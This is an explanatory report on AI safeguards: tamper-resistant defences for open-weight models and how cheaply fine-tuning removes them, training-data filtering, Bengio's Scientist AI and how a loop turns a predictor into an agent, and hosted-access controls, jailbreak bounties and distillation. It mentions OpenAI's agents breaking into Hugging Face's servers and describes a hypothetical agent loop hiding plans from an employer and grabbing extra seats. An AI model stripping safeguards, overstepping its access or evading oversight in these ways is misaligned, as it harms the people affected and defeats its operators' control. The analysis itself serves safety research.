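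The measure is crude. A model that guessed at random would still get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so at 95% compliance it would score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on the same subject, in which case the product overstates the danger. Neither problem accounts for the jump in compliance, which they measured directly on harmful requests.

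### Claims that did not last

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps while preserving harmless abilities, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few dozen. They called it the first method to prove robust under their testing and presented it as evidence that progress was possible.

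Qi, Wei and colleagues, including researchers from Princeton, re-examined TAR and a second method, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025). They argued that durability is difficult to measure and that evaluations can easily go wrong. According to Dombrowski and colleagues' summary of the study, small changes in training settings can be enough to remove safeguards meant to resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues, who decided against using TAR in their own work, cite the same study as evidence that TAR damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

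The problem lies partly in how researchers test their own defences, since an attacker can use methods and settings that they didn't test. *Open Technical Problems* reports that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best defences added after pretraining last for around several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

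Hossain and colleagues went further, applying seven defences to three models. All 21 hardened versions failed against the full set of attacks. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the capability of the Llama models from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. Poor copies of the defences might explain some of these failures, because the researchers built the versions themselves with the original papers' standard settings. That objection doesn't apply to the table above, which uses weights published by the inventors of each defence.

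Some defences helped against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful, then searched for the best settings for each defence. After tampering, Qwen3-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.56 without a defence and 0.07 with one called Booster. On a Llama model, Booster reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

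The weaker attack is closer to accidental tampering than to deliberate tampering, so a defence that survives it might still protect the university group with its medical papers. Even harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness scores in these experiments, and CRL reduced the average score after such fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Defending against fine-tuning may also be the wrong priority. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own machines may not need to change its weights, because they can intervene in its prompts or internal activity while it runs, using far fewer resources. If so, a defence could pass every fine-tuning test and still not stop these easier attacks.

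### Filtering the training data

The strongest results so far come from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and identical except for their data and any later safeguards. Their filter first searched each document for listed terms associated with dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two such terms, about 92% of the pretraining collection, were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, could then identify which of the rest were really about dangerous biology.

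This filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers also tried skipping the classifier and discarding everything the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Many of those documents were harmless, and losing them is a drawback for anyone who wants a model for ordinary biology, but the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what the competing post-training defences withstood. The researchers measured this knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, so the result concerns harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones.

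Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which each model had trained. The price can be estimated. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One modern data-centre chip, sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need between eight and nine hours for this much training, which would cost about $26 at $3 an hour. *Open Technical Problems* similarly suggests that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and says it is unclear whether collecting the data would be much of an obstacle. The safeguard's resistance is therefore impressive compared with other defences, but the training it withstood would use little of a professional team's budget. The result doesn't establish how much training would be enough to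 overcome the safeguard.

Missing knowledge can also come from outside the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant information into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, helped defend against this. But every combination of defences they tested failed when the attack used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

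A model trained on filtered data may not make good use of what it looks up. *Open Technical Problems* points out that human experts find answers on the web more effectively than novices do, and that the same could be true of models, but that nobody seems to have tested this with large models on complicated practical tasks. If models that lack the filtered knowledge turn out to be bad at finding and using it, filtering would protect more than the results of simple question-and-answer tests suggest.

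Filtering appears to work for broad fields of technical knowledge. It is less effective against narrow scientific topics, and much less effective against simple tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking poses a different problem, because defending a network takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

A newer method is meant to avoid the trade-off between a model's knowledge and its safety. The software company AE Studio (2026) describes joint research with Anthropic in which training confines specified kinds of dangerous knowledge to separate modules. The developer can remove these modules before publishing the model and keep them for trusted users. AE Studio says the knowledge stayed out when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. This claim comes from a press release by one of the method's inventors, so it calls for caution, as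 TAR's early results turned out to.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that determined people would defeat the safeguards and tried to estimate how dangerous the model could then become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an opponent who had technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an opponent might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

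Further training reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the full training programme, it scored above the human experts.

The researchers also tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser, specialist data and practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but it was still worse than experts at debugging them. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It also trailed o3 in hacking. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it was roughly level with o3 in biology and 3 to 5 points ahead of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528.

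OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach that level in either field. The company also found that at least one other open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss on most biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

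OpenAI was unusually candid in reporting an unwelcome result, and its budget was far larger than most academic teams could afford. But the company was evaluating its own product. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison with other open models was uneven, because they did not give those models the same extra training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, biasing the comparison against OpenAI's conclusion.

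The decision rested on the model's limited abilities, since its refusals had offered no protection against this opponent. That reasoning becomes harder to use as models improve. It is also weak when each company measures its release against what is already public, because ten small increases could add up to a large one. By November 2025, the update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

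The gpt-oss tests also complicate the case for filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of data from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been halved, and found little difference in biological ability once both had lost their refusals. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing nearly every document about it. But a developer's statement that it filtered the data is weak evidence of tamper resistance unless the developer also says how much it removed.

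### What developers release

*Open Technical Problems* surveyed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, along with six image and video models. None of the documentation mentioned training for tamper resistance. Six of the ten language families reported selecting some data for safety, but in several cases the description was only a few sentences long or concerned data used after pretraining. Developers may do more than they report, so the survey can't prove that nobody used such methods.

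The clearest examples of open-weight models built to resist tampering are still research models, such as those from O'Brien and colleagues, who did not train them to compete with commercial models of the same size. The company Thinking Machines released its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it says that its method includes safety testing and staged releases, and that it is still researching how to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

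Developers have weak incentives to filter their training data, because they bear the cost and may lose customers who need the missing subjects, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Some customers also have good reasons to want a model without refusals. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified their work as an attack. CBS News reports this in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, along with a letter from more than 70 companies urging governments not to ban open weights.

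### Who is deterred

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs counted the models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. These figures count pages on the site, so there are probably fewer distinct sets of weights. A language model did the sorting, which will have introduced some errors.

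At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of them published only one. Output rose from about 89 models a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025. With the tool, a single command could do a job that had required knowledge of a model's internals. A safeguard that depends on few people having a skill can quickly lose its value when someone turns that skill into software.

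10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. The count does not measure how much harm anyone did with them.

People who defend work on tamper resistance can accept all the failures above, because they argue that making safeguards harder to remove will lead some people to give up. Although Qi and colleagues criticize these methods, they say in the abstract of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that durable safeguards hold "the promise of raising adversaries' costs", and they warn against over-relying on the methods "in their current state". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated people remain a concern.

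Critics reply that removing these safeguards still takes very little effort. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the barriers "frighteningly low" even though the number of steps needed has risen from a few to hundreds and then thousands. It adds that a capable model could help with the engineering needed to defeat a safeguard. Attackers would then need less skill, even if the number of steps stayed the same.

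On refusals, the critics have the stronger argument, because one published copy saves everyone else the cost of the modification. A defence that discouraged 99% of the 1,055 known producers would still have left about ten. A safeguard that cost tens of dollars to remove would discourage few of them. One that cost several million dollars to remove might stop nearly all of them, since most appear to be individuals or small groups.

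Filtering is more likely to require that much effort, because anyone publishing a modified copy would first have to restore the missing knowledge. Once someone has done so, however, copies multiply. The average original in the 10a Labs count has 2.4 repackaged copies, and one producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 made by other people. One account responsible for 936 copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but its disappearance does not affect copies under other accounts or on other sites.

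## Systems designed not to act on their own

Filtering keeps knowledge of a dangerous subject out of a model. Some researchers would rather build a model that has broad knowledge but pursues no goals and takes no actions of its own. It would answer questions and leave any action to people, so it would have no reason to deceive its operators or resist a shutdown. This safety property is much broader than a refusal to discuss pathogens.

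### Scientist AI

The best-known advocate of this approach is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped develop deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. The paper argues that an AI can be dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI would have no goals and very few affordances.

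It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The world model gives more weight to theories that fit the data and to theories that are short:

weight of theory T ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T)

The inference machine then averages over the theories, so that the probability of answer Y to question X is

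P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

with the sum taken over all theories T. Suppose two theories explain a hospital's records of a drug equally well, but one takes three more bits to write down. The longer theory gets an eighth of the other's weight, which makes the weights 1/9 and 8/9. If the short theory implies that the drug harms 1% of patients with kidney disease and the long one implies 40%, the answer is 8/9 × 0.01 + 1/9 × 0.40, or about 5%. A system that simply picked the best theory would have said 1%. In practice nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum.

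The design leaves out several things that agents have. The inference machine keeps no memory from one question to the next. It cannot choose between answers, because each question has a single correct probability given the data and the weights. Its training does not depend on what happens after someone uses an answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this last property consequence invariance. Many of them work at LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI.

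Ordinary language models learn by imitating text written by people who had goals. The 2026 paper therefore proposes converting most training text into records of who said what. "This drug is safe" becomes "this company wrote that the drug is safe", and the system has to work out separately whether the claim is true. The paper lists requirements for this conversion but gives no finished algorithm.

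### Tool AI and AI services

The idea of an AI that only advises is older than today's language models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He wrote that a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it alongside alternatives and lets the user decide. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route better than most people can but does not drive the car.

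Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AI does not have to be a single system. In his model, which he called comprehensive AI services, many separate systems would each do a bounded task, and some would develop new services. Together they could do anything a single superhuman agent could. Some services would have to take actions, such as making payments, but none would pursue a broad goal of its own over a long period.

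Scientist AI is closest to Karnofsky's tool, but Bengio and his co-authors also specify how to train it. Karnofsky described how software presents its results, and a developer can change that presentation without changing the underlying calculation.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

Suppose a traveller in Montreal wants to be in Lisbon by noon on Friday for less than $900. A predictor cannot book anything. But a programmer can write a short program that has access to the traveller's browser and credit card, and that does the following:

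1. It lists some possible next steps, such as searching an airline's site or buying a particular ticket.
2. For each step, it asks the predictor how probable it is that the traveller will reach Lisbon on time and within budget if the program takes that step.
3. It takes the step with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to its record of events and starts again.

If h is the record so far and Q is the predictor, the program chooses the action a that maximises

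Q(goal | h, a)

and then adds a and its result to h. Say the predictor gives 0.88 for a direct flight at $870 and 0.71 for a cheaper one with a tight connection. The program buys the direct flight. When the airline cancels it on Wednesday night, the cancellation goes into the record, the probabilities change and the program books something else. Nobody had to write a rule about cancellations.

The predictor only returns numbers, and the program only picks the largest number and carries out the step beside it. Neither has a goal in any interesting sense, but together they pursue one and adapt to obstacles. They may also pursue it in ways the traveller would not have chosen. For example, a step that reserves seats on three refundable flights and cancels two of them later might score highest, at 0.96. The program would then take seats from other passengers, because the predictor was asked only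 about reaching Lisbon.

Bengio and colleagues, who support building such systems, described the same conversion in 2025 and said a user might do it deliberately or by accident. They also noted that people can use an ordinary language model as an agent even before anyone has trained it to follow instructions, by putting the goal in the prompt and treating the output as the next action.

"The system takes no actions" is therefore a weak safety property, judged by the effort needed to break it. Converting the predictor into a system that acts requires no training and no access to the weights, only permission to query the predictor many times. With 20 possible steps at each of 15 stages, the trip to Lisbon would take 300 predictions. For a task this simple, a competent programmer could probably write the loop in a day. The predictor itself would still have no goals, which is a more limited property.

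### What the loop lacks

Users of the forum LessWrong debated at length whether that remaining property is worth much, in comments on a summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One participant objected that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. They argued that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves", even though the model is unchanged.

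A defender of the approach replied that powerful agents are worrying because training has selected their outputs for their effects. If people try to block the intended effect, such an agent changes its outputs to get around them. An honest predictor's answers depend on what is true and do not change to steer the listener, so using them does not turn the predictor into the dangerous kind of system. The defender conceded, however, that a feedback loop around the predictor could in principle easily produce dangerous agency.

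The defender is right about the predictor, but the program that runs it in a loop picks each action for its effect on the goal. If the traveller's employer is likely to cancel the trip, actions that keep the employer from finding out will score higher. Bengio and his co-authors argue more generally that avoiding interference and gaining resources help an agent with almost any goal. Their argument also applies when the goal is in a program outside the model.

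The loop still differs from an agent whose training rewarded success. Its goal is written in the program, where the operator can read, change or delete it, whereas such an agent may have learned goals that nobody can find in its weights. The predictor is also not trying to make the plan succeed, so it should answer honestly if the operator asks how the plan will affect other people. These are large advantages for an operator who wants to stay in control, but someone who wants a harmful agent will not ask about side effects.

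The loop probably also performs worse, because it has not been trained to act, can only take steps that are already on its list, and needs many predictions for each step. Nobody can measure how much worse it would be for Scientist AI until that system exists.

### Whether the predictor could refuse

The predictor might seem able to protect itself by declining questions that look like part of a harmful plan. In the 2026 design, it does not decline anything. It estimates a probability for whatever statement it receives, and a separate guardrail decides whether to release the estimate. The guardrail asks the predictor about a harmful event H that the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if

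logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it) ≥ α

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and α is a threshold that the designers set. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 0.1% to 1%, the left-hand side is about 2.3. With α at 1, the system returns "no prediction".

Bengio and colleagues place this guardrail in the scaffold, their term for the ordinary code that connects the predictor to the world. This placement makes sense because a predictor that adjusted its answers to prevent harm would be choosing outputs for their consequences, which the design is meant to rule out. But it also makes the guardrail an external filter, as easy to remove as Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Training the predictor itself to refuse would compromise its honesty, and the record of open-weight models suggests that someone with the weights could soon undo the training.

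The paper's main theorem doesn't cover this situation. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The paper groups untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the honest ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, a mental-health chatbot has 100 users with 100 critical moments each, and a predictor would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of making them all would be 10^(−20,000). The paper doesn't claim that the errors are independent, and it says neither C nor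 R can be computed directly in practice.

The definition of "dangerous" matters more for a developer who modifies the system. It refers to a predictor running behind its guardrail, so the theorem does not cover the same predictor without one. The paper explicitly excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also notes that many answers, each acceptable alone, could add up to a harmful course of action, and it leaves that problem to whoever builds a concrete system. A loop like the traveller's sends the predictor hundreds of small questions, so even a developer who kept the guardrail would have to solve this problem.

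### The economic pressure towards agents

Even a developer with no harmful purpose has reasons to turn such a system into an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will lose out to agents because agents don't have to wait for people, who are slow and expensive, to approve each step. Branwen also argued that agents should become more intelligent, because they can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time.

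The history of language models mostly supports him. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model fresh from pretraining is not goal-directed. Companies then turned such models into assistants, and outside developers put them in loops with tools. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, OpenAI, Google and others were investing heavily in agents by June 2025, aiming to create virtual employees. They had begun to reward models for whole sequences of actions that solved a mathematical or programming problem. TIME reports that the best score on a test of real software engineering tasks rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. A model can score higher if it has seen some of the problems before, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise.

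The same history suggests that a loop alone is not enough to make an effective agent. In the LessWrong exchange, a participant who thought that such loops could create agents admitted that the results so far were poor, even if they "sorta" worked. The large gains came when companies trained the models to act. A commercial developer who put Scientist AI in a loop might therefore be disappointed, and the obvious next step would be to train the predictor on the outcomes of its actions. The 2026 paper warns that this would bring back the pressure towards hidden goals that the design excludes. To do this training, the developer would need the weights or a provider willing to sell that kind of fine-tuning.

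Gwern predicts a tendency, which leaves room for tools in work where people want to make the decisions themselves. A doctor, for example, may want only a probability. Bengio told TIME that the supposed need for agents is a false choice, because AI could advance science without them. That may be true for society as a whole, but a company whose rival sells an agent that does the whole job has to find customers who prefer advice. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported that Bengio acknowledged most leading laboratories were still betting on agents, under pressure to make profits quickly and cut costs.

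### What the proponents propose instead

Bengio and his co-authors acknowledged in 2025 that "bad actors" could turn the system into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes. To protect against this, they proposed guardrails built from Scientist AI itself, security around access to it, and law.

The guardrail could also supervise agents that other companies build. Before such an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. In the short term, the researchers planned to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, though they expected weaker assurances than from a system trained from scratch. The design suits this use because the agent's operator wants the guardrail to work. A guardrail with no goals of its own is also less likely to collude with the agent it is checking.

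TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent. An operator would then be paying for a second advanced model to check the first, and could save that money by switching the guardrail off.

In practice, securing access to a system means hosting it. The provider would learn little from a single question about flights to Lisbon, but 300 closely related questions in an hour would look like an automated loop. The provider would still have to tell harmful loops from useful ones. The provider could also build an agent itself.

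Bengio and his co-authors say that technical solutions alone cannot deal with misuse, and they look to legislation, legal incentives and international treaties to address the remaining risk. They regard global coordination as the only way out of the race to build more autonomous systems. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system already provides many of the benefits. That depends on how useful the safer system is. If Gwern is right that agents will be markedly more capable, every government that signs such a treaty will be giving up capability and will worry that others are not.

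LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) addresses the concern about Scientist AI's competitiveness by allowing the complete system to search databases, run code and use other tools, provided that the predictor is not trained on feedback from the results. The paper describes this as leaving actions to separate code that people can audit. This makes Scientist AI more competitive, but it means that even the unmodified product takes actions, and its safety depends on the predictor's honesty and on code that the operator controls.

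### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World. He planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms.

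LawZero's most substantial publication on the design since then is the safety argument of July 2026, which is theoretical. Its *Research* page also lists a non-technical overview of Scientist AI and an experimental study of existing language models. The study found that models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could often identify which sentence had been affected. This finding is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but the study did not test Scientist AI.

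The page offers no Scientist AI model for outsiders to use. Later that July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chip maker NVIDIA, which it called essential for training and evaluating "core components" of the system at scale. This suggests that the main work of building the system still lay ahead. In the autumn, the introduction to CBS News' interview with Bengio, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, still described safe and trustworthy AI as something LawZero "strives to develop".

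LawZero may have unpublished prototypes. One difficulty is scale. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors wrote that researchers had tried the proposed methods for generating theories only in narrow fields, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to write.

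## Rules enforced from someone else's server

Anyone who holds a copy of an AI system can delete its filter, retrain it to change what it refuses, or run it in a loop that takes actions. A customer with hosted access has no copy, so they can rewrite their own program but cannot change the weights or the provider's filters.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this way of releasing AI its name. Shevlane saw AI software as a tool that people can use at "arm's length", as well as information that developers can share. The developer has to restrict what people do with the system and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape those restrictions. Shevlane argued that a cloud service gives the developer more scope to do both than software on the user's own hardware.

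### The path of one request

Take a biotechnology company that uses Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. The company's program asks how to redesign the outer shell of a virus that carries gene therapy into cells. Gene therapists need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. On a typical hosted service, the request would go through these stages:

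1. The server checks the account. The request carries a secret key that identifies the customer, and the server rejects it if the provider has closed the account.
2. An input filter reads the question. If the filter flags it, the server can refuse or pass the question to a less capable model.
3. The model writes an answer, unless its refusal training leads it to decline.
4. An output filter checks the answer before it leaves the server.
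5. The server logs the exchange.
6. The provider searches its logs for abuse, including patterns that no single request would reveal. If it finds any, it can suspend the account, and the customer's next request fails at the first stage.

The company's programmers can reword the question, remove every check from their own software and use the answer however they like, but they cannot skip any stage that runs on the server.

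Customers with hosted access are outside users who don't own the system, so jailbreak tests are the right evidence here. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the previous version, reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if its safeguards were absent. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concedes that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

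The company was describing its own product, so the figures warrant some caution. But a provider that discovers a jailbreak can change the filter for every customer at once, whereas Stability AI could not fix the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations with identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Nachez (*Same model, different safeguards*, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the protective layer of the June versions as a configuration applied while the model runs, separate from the weights.

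The biotechnology company's question therefore goes to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models if it comes from an ordinary account, but Mythos 5.1 can answer it if the account is in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants and that only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at the time. That month, OpenAI was also planning less restrictive cyber safeguards for vetted users of its model GPT-6 Astra.

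The claim "It gives no help with redesigning viruses" therefore applies only to one kind of account on one date. Anthropic also keeps a version without any safeguards, which it calls "helpful-only", for testing. The refusals a customer sees depend on which version the company connects to that customer's account.

Anthropic has reasons to keep adjusting the settings. Its June filters were deliberately broad and sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but would have affected biologists far more often than novelists. By September, the company had made its biology filters 85% less likely to flag harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. It had also begun to let Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in software, though not write programs that exploit them, so programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions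 from the cyber safeguards.

Hosting a model lets the provider help a virologist without helping a poisoner, if it can tell them apart. A publisher of open weights doesn't have this option, because everyone downloads the same file. With Mythos 5.1, the protection depends on how well organisations are vetted and how well each approved organisation controls its own staff and passwords.

### The Cursor cut-off

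A provider can also withdraw access altogether. Cursor lets programmers write software with AI models from several companies. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that its contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It did not accuse Cursor of any breach.

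OpenAI could have blocked Cursor's account within minutes but gave 76 days' notice, the longest its contract provided for. During that time it withheld new models, including Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) noted that European rules on switching cloud services protect customers only when they choose to leave a provider.

The cut-off never happened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build, which now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement strengthens protections on how customers may use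 OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

OpenAI appears to have obtained better terms by threatening to leave, without proving a breach in court. A licensor whose software is already on the customer's machines has much less leverage. But the case is poor evidence about safety, because OpenAI and SpaceX compete in AI and their leaders had spent much of the year in litigation. The plan also would not have kept OpenAI's models from Cursor's users, who Constantin points out could have kept using them by connecting their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices.

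Losing access is a penalty (F in the condition g > c + qF) that the provider can impose itself. The size of the penalty depends on how much the customer needs the service and how easily they could open another account. It is close to zero for someone using a false name and a new email address.

### Customers who fine-tune a hosted model

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting version on its servers. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi reported that they had undone the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples at a training cost of less than 20 cents.

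That is about as cheap as removing refusals from an open-weight model, so hosting had done little to protect the refusals themselves. The provider still has its usual filters, and it can inspect the training examples and test the new version before the customer uses it. It can also refuse to sell fine-tuning for its most capable models.

The provider also decides how long the modified version lasts. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that when OpenAI retires those models, every version customers have fine-tuned from them stops working the same day. A customer who had removed a model's refusals would lose that work, and so would a hospital that had spent months training a model to summarise X-ray reports. The thousands of uncensored models that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face have no such shutdown date.

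### Copying a model through its outputs

A customer who cannot obtain a model's weights can still collect its answers and train another model on them, a process called distillation. The copy runs on the customer's own machines without the provider's filters or logs, and the provider cannot suspend access to it.

In March 2023, Stanford researchers gave an early public demonstration of training one model on another's output. They had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then used them to fine-tune a small model from Meta. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make. In a blind comparison, five of the student researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

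That near tie overstated how good the copy was. Later in 2023, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, studied such copies and found that they imitated the larger model's style well but remained much less accurate. Their confident prose had fooled the raters. Distillation works better when the copier starts with a strong model and collects far more answers, and the leading companies now worry about copying of this kind.

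In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so limits on individual accounts would not have been enough to stop the copying. Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because it relies largely on Anthropic's own records.

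Anthropic has since added technical obstacles. When a filter identifies a request to Fable 5 as part of a distillation attempt, the request goes to a weaker model. With Fable 5.1, the company also changed the API. Customers could previously edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the transcript of the model's reasoning, and copiers had used this to extract that reasoning. From 1 September, the server blocked such edits for new accounts. Existing accounts could still make them for the time being, because an immediate change would have broken some customers' software.

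Anthropic presents distillation as a safety risk because someone could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. It also has a commercial reason to object, since a copy competes with the original at a fraction of the development cost. The commercial motive does not make the safety argument wrong, but the argument applies more to some abilities than to others. If the filters work, someone copying Fable 5.1 gets its answers about programming but only a weaker model's answers about redesigning viruses, so distillation would spread general ability faster than the specialised knowledge that the filters cover.

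The dispute over Cursor may have involved similar worries, since the December agreement covers outputs as well as models, and a coding tool handles a great many outputs.

### Leaked weights and open-weight rivals

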